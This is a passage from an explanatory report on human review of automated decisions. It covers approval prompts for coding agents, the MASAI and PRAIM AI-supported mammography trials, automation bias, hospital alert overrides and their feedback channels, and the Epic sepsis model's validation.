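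The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have approved out of fatigue. Of their respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, though what they actually do may differ.

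Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems, and said in March that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. The advice makes sense if the developer reviews carefully, but the approval click doesn't show whether they did. When something goes wrong, the click makes the developer look responsible for a command that, on Anthropic's figures, about 19 in 20 testers would have approved late in a session. A fuller record of what the agent did and what the developer saw would help show who was at fault, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

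## Breast-cancer screening: deciding which cases need which human reading

Asking developers to approve only the riskiest commands would allocate human attention by risk. Breast screening has better evidence on whether this works. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women used an AI risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram (breast X-ray).

### Ordinary double reading

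European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In Germany they read it independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and two radiologists settle difficult cases together. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests.

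A second reading rarely finds another cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of the radiologists who do these readings. Even with two readers, German screening found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

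### How the Swedish trial allocated its radiologists

The trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers all 105,934 women who took part between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported or ordinary reading. Neither she nor the staff who took the images knew which. The radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so those who liked the software couldn't choose to use it.

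In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to switch these marks on only after reading the images without them. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

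A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram and made every decision. Lång and colleagues note that this fits existing medical law, while the legal position of software that reads alone is unsettled. This arrangement also means that a lone radiologist may have to answer for a cancer that a second reader would have caught, even though there was no second reader because of the software's score.

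Lång and colleagues break down the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score. (The table omits 306 whose images the software failed to score.)

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist read only 7% of the mammograms, but those contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. MASAI's designers also made use of an effect seen in airport screeners, who miss more weapons when weapons are rare. The designers expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an image was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. But if a cancer wrongly gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the image, and that radiologist has been told that cancer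 is unlikely.

The radiologists did not always follow the software's flags. In the whole trial, they recalled only 39% of the women it flagged as extra high risk. Whether they were right not to recall the other 61% depends on how many of those women turned out to have cancer.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The table combines the 2025 results with those Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported after following the women for at least two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

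| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The readings include meetings about difficult cases, which didn't become noticeably more common. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, the drop in readings for the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

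Because the trial tested several changes together, it can't show how much of the gain came from sending radiologists to the right cases, telling them the AI's score, or showing them its marks. The second radiologist probably wasn't the main reason, since every case in the control group also had two readers. All the reading took place at one centre, using one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Most of the radiologists there were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

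### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening has cleared the woman and before her next screening is due. MASAI's main purpose was to compare how often interval cancers occurred in the two groups.

The number and speed of readings would look just as good if radiologists were clearing images carelessly. Interval cancers reveal such mistakes because they occur in women whom the radiologists had cleared. They are like the wrong denials at the American insurers that nobody appealed, except that a cancer registry eventually records many of these cancers.

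Even the number of cancers found at screening isn't enough, because it can rise when screening detects more slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Of MASAI's 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Reassuringly, there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

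The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the other group's 1.76, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, more accurately calls it nonsignificant.

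The share of cancers found at screening was significantly higher in the AI group (80.5%) than in the ordinary group (73.8%). Medical researchers call this share "sensitivity", but it isn't the sensitivity that d′ measures. The difference needs careful interpretation because doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the ordinary group, although random assignment should give two groups of this size about the same number of women with cancer. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Women in the ordinary group probably had some similar cancers that hadn't yet caused symptoms. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group may also be overdiagnosis. If the first explanation is right, the next round of screening should find more cancers in the ordinary group than in the AI group. MASAI's lead investigator also wants results from later rounds and an analysis of costs, according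 to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake. To separate these from real misses, radiologists can go back to the earlier images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for 429 women, sorting their images into those with no sign of cancer, minimal signs and signs that the readers should have acted on. In earlier research, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had highly suspicious signs. At that rate, perhaps 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's ordinary group were avoidable misses.

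Interval cancers are also too rare for judging individual radiologists. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would expect about nine, and chance alone could make that three or fifteen. The measure works for a whole screening programme, but the results take years. MASAI, for example, screened its last woman in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026.

### Germany's PRAIM study: a second look after a "normal" verdict

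*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI software from the company Vara. Double reading continued with or without the AI viewer. The software acted only after the radiologist had made a decision.

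The software tagged more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone read them. It rated another 1.5% highly suspicious but did not show this to the radiologist at first. If the radiologist judged one of these normal, a "safety net" alert appeared as a check on that decision, showing the suspicious area and prompting a second look.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught a few of them. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

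The radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged normal, but they recalled 1,905 women to do so. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do, and the AI group would still have had 17% more cancer diagnoses than the control group. However, this calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it can't show how many they and the software both missed.

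### What PRAIM's lack of randomisation does to its results

PRAIM's main result is a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). These figures come from a statistical model because the two groups weren't comparable. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for harder examinations, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once.

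The researchers hadn't foreseen this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
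| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the difference in cancers and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment may well be right, since some groups of radiologists recall far more women than others and the groups differed in how often they used AI. Several checks by Eisemann and colleagues also supported the result. But the claim that AI didn't increase recalls depends on this adjustment, whereas MASAI simply compared two randomly assigned groups. At least one of PRAIM's researchers also worked for Vara. The 204 cancers found after alerts are stronger evidence, because the radiologist had first judged each of those cases normal.

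The extra cancers in PRAIM were also less clearly important. In situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The 2025 results don't include interval cancers, so they can't show whether finding the in situ cancers helped the women.

### When the AI suggestion is wrong

Good average results can hide what happens when the software is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

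| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small and involved no real patients. It also measured whether radiologists chose the right category, and choosing a neighbouring one doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

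False reassurance from the AI may be especially dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of one. Eye tracking showed that they also examined those images less closely. This is a direct concern for MASAI's lone readers, who see a low score before they see the image.

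Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of brain scans. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, the study can't rule out a smaller effect on experts. Experts may also find it easier to dismiss a false alarm, which points to something they can inspect, than to notice something the AI missed.

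### What deciding first can and can't prevent

If radiologists decide before they see the AI's answer, it can't influence their first look at the image. The software can also record that first decision, so a hospital can count how often radiologists change a wrong decision to a right one, and the reverse. PRAIM's researchers could count the 204 cancers only because the alerts came after the radiologist's first decision.

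But MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score first, and PRAIM's saw the "normal" tag, so both studies gave the software's reassurance in advance and withheld its detailed warnings until later. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. These figures don't show whether the radiologists were using their time sensibly or missing things.

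Making a decision before seeing the AI's assessment also doesn't stop people from deferring to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's assessment. Some changed their category because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. Others changed it because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, committing to an answer first brought no overall benefit.

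PRAIM's safety net limits this problem because it prompts radiologists to reconsider only "normal" verdicts, never suspicious ones. A wrong alert can therefore cause an unnecessary recall, as happened to 337 women, but can't cause a radiologist to abandon a correct one. The safety net doesn't help when the radiologist and the software both miss the cancer. A radiologist who expects an alert may also search less carefully the first time. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow as radiologists become used to AI, and PRAIM covered only an early period of use.

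### Colonoscopy and the possible loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a 2025 study from Poland on what happened when doctors who were used to this help worked without it.

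The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop matters because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The doctors were experienced, so the study attracted attention as evidence that AI makes people lose skills.

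There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics also became busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The strongest reason is that colonoscopies with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the software itself made doctors worse, something else probably lowered the rate for everyone.

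Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to alert them. That habit would still harm patients when the software was off, but it might disappear after a few days without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also advises caution about the finding, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) says evidence is still scarce.

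The MASAI trial offers a small piece of evidence against rapid loss of skill in mammography. The same 16 radiologists read both groups' images, so a decline in their unaided reading should have shown up in the group screened without AI. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the same as the screening programme had found before the trial. However, random assignment meant they regularly read images without AI, which may have kept them in practice. A clinic that used AI for every mammogram would lose that practice and would have no unaided readings to reveal a decline.

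### Maintaining the allocation, and copying it elsewhere

When a risk score determines how many people read an examination, setting its threshold is a safety decision. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI's first 40,000 women, 21% got a 1 and only 7% got a 10. This did no obvious harm there, but if a new X-ray machine shifted the scores downwards, fewer women would get a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers connected Google's software to live cases at 12 sites in the British health service, the scores differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

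Model curators therefore need to watch the distribution of scores and where later cancers occur. MASAI's researchers planned to keep the trial's mammograms to test new versions of the software against known outcomes. In PRAIM, meetings between radiologists and the software company revealed that radiologists were switching viewers because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function, which was added during the study. A usage log would have recorded the switching but not the reason for it.

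Other organisations can copy the allocation more easily than the follow-up. Breast-screening programmes can discover missed cancers because the cancers usually cause symptoms and end up in a registry. A bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. It could instead ask a second reviewer to check a random sample of the cases that the software rated easy, without showing the reviewer the score or the first decision. If 2% of those decisions were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors. The same method would fail in breast screening, where radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. A second reading of 1,000 of those would probably find nothing, whether or not the first radiologist had been careful.

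## Hospital alerts: getting clinicians' overrides back to the people who maintain the system

In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI alerted radiologists on fewer than one examination in 50. Doctors who prescribe drugs get alerts far more often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae et al., 2022) reports that software in a Seoul emergency department raised an alert for about one medication order in ten. Doctors dismiss most such alerts, and some of those dismissals contain information that the people who maintain the system could use to fix it.

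### How alerts work and how often clinicians dismiss them

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, an alert appears. An interruptive alert stops the doctor until they respond, while a passive one only shows a message. Most prescribing alerts follow fixed rules, as Cigna's PxDx does.

Deterioration alerts, which warn that a patient may be getting worse, often rely on a statistical model. Every 15 minutes, one model widely used in American hospitals scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

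A clinician overrides an alert by carrying on without doing what it suggests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%.

How often clinicians override alerts depends partly on how easy the hospital makes it to continue with the prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders.

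### What an override can mean

A doctor may override an alert out of carelessness, because the alert is wrong, or because a sound general rule doesn't suit the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an example of the last. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts recommending treatment for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The reason they chose most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which seems sensible before changing a patient's drugs.

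To tell these explanations apart, hospitals can ask experts to read the patients' records for a sample of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) found that 68% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings were appropriate, although the sample came from the doctors who overrode most often. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) found that 29% of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs and kidney function were appropriate. Doctors overrode both kinds of alert at high rates, but most of the kidney alerts were worth heeding.

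Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 alerts. The reviewers judged separately whether the alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded appropriately.

| | Doctor's response appropriate | Doctor's response inappropriate | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert suited the patient | 13 | 15 (overrides) | 0 |
| Alert didn't suit the patient | 340 (overrides) | 8 | 6 |

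Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides were correct. They rejected 96% of the unsuitable alerts, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 suitable ones, a false-override rate of 54%. Someone who looked only at the overrides would find the doctors nearly always right and miss that they had overridden more than half of the suitable alerts.

The 54% is uncertain because it rests on 28 alerts, and the researchers chose types of alert that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal before they settled on a joint answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the doctors' responses. Poly and colleagues found much higher agreement in other studies, between 0.79 and 0.97.

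The review also showed that the hospital's log was unreliable. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but doctors had overridden at least 155 of those 182, typically by deleting the prescription and ordering the same thing again within 48 hours.

The 340 justified overrides include both overrides of faulty rules and sensible exceptions to sound ones, because Park and colleagues asked only whether the alert suited the patient. Someone also has to check the rule to tell the two apart.

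### "Cranky comments" that revealed broken rules

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, clinicians could type a reason when they overrode an alert. The hospital kept these comments for audit and didn't normally send them to the people who maintained the alerts. A student reading them noticed that some were remarkably angry. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then investigated whether the angry clinicians' complaints were justified.

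The researchers collected comments from May 2015 to March 2017. In that time, 282 rules displayed at least one alert, and 120 of those rules had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, one researcher read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second researcher checked the overall finding.

They called a rule "broken" if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. If it had worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart, they called it improvable. They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with neither problem. The 75 rules with a fault made up 27% of all the rules in use. Some of the broken rules may have worked well most of the time, since a single wrong alert was enough to count.

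The comments often pointed to the cause:

- One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. Clinicians objected that the potassium level was normal. The rule fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning a damaged blood sample) in place of a number. After the maintenance team fixed it, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.
- Another recommended a beta blocker for patients with heart disease. One clinician replied, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it in a separate class that the rule left out.
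- A third asked for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine. It included people who used the drug only as eye drops, who don't need the tests.

The digoxin and carvedilol rules were broken. The cyclosporine rule worked as written, but its designers hadn't considered eye drops. Overriding it for one patient was a sensible exception, but when the same exception came up in many patients, it showed that the rule needed changing.

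The researchers also tested ways to decide which rules to investigate first. Because 75 of the 120 rules had faults, picking 20 at random would find about 12 faulty ones.

| How the rules were ranked | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained text classifier | 17 |

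The number of comments didn't help, perhaps because clinicians also comment to explain sensible exceptions. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work to build.

In the end Partners chose an even simpler method, a daily email to the maintenance team containing all the override comments from the past 24 hours, with the cranky ones highlighted. The 120 rules had drawn about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters each, so a person could read them all in a few minutes.

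Clinicians can't comment on an alert that failed to appear, so override comments don't reveal missing alerts. Partners therefore also watches for sudden changes in how often each rule fires, and for changes to the rules and the medical codes they depend on. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that updated codes and software upgrades were recurring causes of faults across hospitals.

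### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked clinicians to look for bad alerts, whereas Partners waited for complaints. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Vanderbilt's programme, called Clickbusters. Vanderbilt had 419 alerts that together fired about 488,000 times a week. Users accepted 1.5% of all the alerts that fired and 9.1% of those that interrupted them.

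Volunteers, mostly clinicians with some training in customising the records system, each picked one or more alerts. They read the alert's logic and history, looked at when people overrode it, asked frequent recipients what they thought of it, and checked the medical evidence. They then discussed possible changes with the affected departments, made and tested the changes, and monitored the results. Staff made the changes for volunteers who couldn't.

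The organisers turned this into a competition. A volunteer could earn 4 points for analysing an alert, 2 for designing a change, 4 for building it and 5 for evaluating it. The organisers multiplied the total by a score for how burdensome and complicated the alert was. Winners got gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. Giving evaluation the most points was a good idea, because people easily skip it once a change is live.

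| | Round 1 (March to May 2020) | Round 2 (June to September 2020) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 | 20 | 24 (some took part twice) |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Left alone | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Fewer alerts per week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

This cut weekly alerts by about 15%. The pandemic was changing hospital work at the same time, so the researchers adjusted for it. If unmodified alerts fired 20% less often after a round, the researchers counted only 80% of the drop in the modified ones.

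More than half of the reduction came from one unnecessary chronic care alert, which had fired about 41,000 times a week. A primary care doctor without the special training found it. The programme's leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and volunteers spent from two hours to more than 20.

McCoy and colleagues measured how many alerts went away, but not whether patients were better off. Turning off a useful alert would have improved this measure just as much as turning off a useless one. The discussions with affected departments gave some protection against this, and the volunteers left 32 alerts unchanged. A stronger check would be for experts to review a sample of cases in which the old alert would have fired and the new one didn't.

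A few alerts seem to cause many of the overrides elsewhere too. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*). Clinicians overrode the worst of them, a reminder to verify a patient's medications, 99% of the time. It fired when doctors opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part. But Mayo's experts attributed four of the alerts to regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply switch those off.

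### The Epic sepsis model: when the curators work for someone else

Partners and Vanderbilt could edit their own rules, but hospitals had much less control over the sepsis model that the records company Epic released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. They could choose the score that triggered an alert, but they could not change how much weight the model gave each piece of information. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model from 405,000 patient encounters and that outside researchers were concerned about its opacity.

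Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. (Some news reports wrongly said that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.)

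At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of the other patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The following numbers come from applying these rates to the 2,552 stays with sepsis and about 35,900 without.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
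| Sepsis | about 840 | about 1,710 |
| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 |

Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed 88% of them. The model also helped little with the cases that mattered most, because it identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed (MedCity News, 2021).

The two sets of results differed largely because Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what counts as predicting sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded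 scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that wasn't clinically meaningful.

A nurse who dismissed a hundred false alarms could do nothing about this problem, and neither could the hospital's own software staff. Raising the alert threshold would have reduced the false alarms but made the system miss more cases of sepsis.

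Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outperformed the first version at all four health systems where it was tested. The table shows the second version's results with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

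| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The new version still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. This version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

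A vendor's correction helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, suppress repeated alerts and plan how staff will handle false alarms. In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI also recommended that hospitals monitor AI tools in use and report safety problems confidentially. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Makers of software that counts as a device must tell the agency about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury.

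### Six steps from an override to a better alert

The hospital programmes suggest what a working feedback channel needs.

1. Record the reason. The form should take seconds to fill in and leave room for free text. The system should save the alert and the patient data behind it, so that someone can later see what the clinician saw.
2. Sort the reports. Someone groups them by rule and checks a sample against patients' records to separate faulty alerts, sensible exceptions and clinicians' mistakes. A list of cranky words can help decide where to start.
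3. Assign an owner. Each alert needs a named person who can decide what happens to it. At Mayo, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, and the hospital's panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise the alert. Its logic was sound, but the hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. It took interviews with staff to find that out.
4. Change the model or rule. The owner may correct it, narrow it, move it to a better moment in the clinician's work or turn it off. If a vendor controls the model, the owner needs a contact there who can act on the report, and the power to switch the alert off in the meantime.
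5. Retest. The owner checks that the alert still appears when it should, as well as staying silent when it shouldn't appear, and then watches it in use. Partners' correction for cyclosporine eye drops brought no significant drop in alerts, which the team would never have known without looking.
6. Answer the person who reported the problem. The AI Act's reporting duties leave this step out, and hospitals can easily forget it too. Partners' daily email tells the maintenance team what clinicians think, but it doesn't tell clinicians what the team did. Vanderbilt's procedure does suggest contacting people who left comments.

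If nobody answers their comments, clinicians have little reason to keep writing useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) describes poor records at two Saudi hospitals, where users gave no reason for 38% of overrides and chose "physician approved override", which explains nothing, for another 43%. They typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

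### Why overrides make poor training data

Hospitals could automate the whole process by training a model to hide the alerts that clinicians usually override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that systems that learn from prescribers' responses have proved feasible in single-hospital studies. Developers of other AI systems do something similar when they train directly on people's ratings.

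Overrides are noisy labels, meaning that they would often teach the model the wrong answer. In Park and colleagues' sample, treating every override as proof of a bad alert would be right for 340 of 355 overrides, but the 15 errors would include more than half of the useful alerts. A model that learned to copy the doctors would hide those alerts, so doctors would no longer have the chance to notice them. With the kidney alerts, about 70% of the labels would be wrong. It is much safer to use overrides to choose which alerts experts should examine, and then use the experts' judgements as training data.

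Patient outcomes can also be misleading for evaluating or retraining a model, because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent sepsis in 80 of the 200. The records now show 120 cases, so the alerts appear right 12% of the time rather than 20%. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will learn to rate patients like those 80 as low risk. It may then stop flagging them, and doctors may stop treating them early.

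The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered antibiotics and a culture, a test for infection. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the false alarm as a success. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the new model look more accurate than it was. They found it reassuring that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so that comparison can't reveal any effect the alerts were already having.

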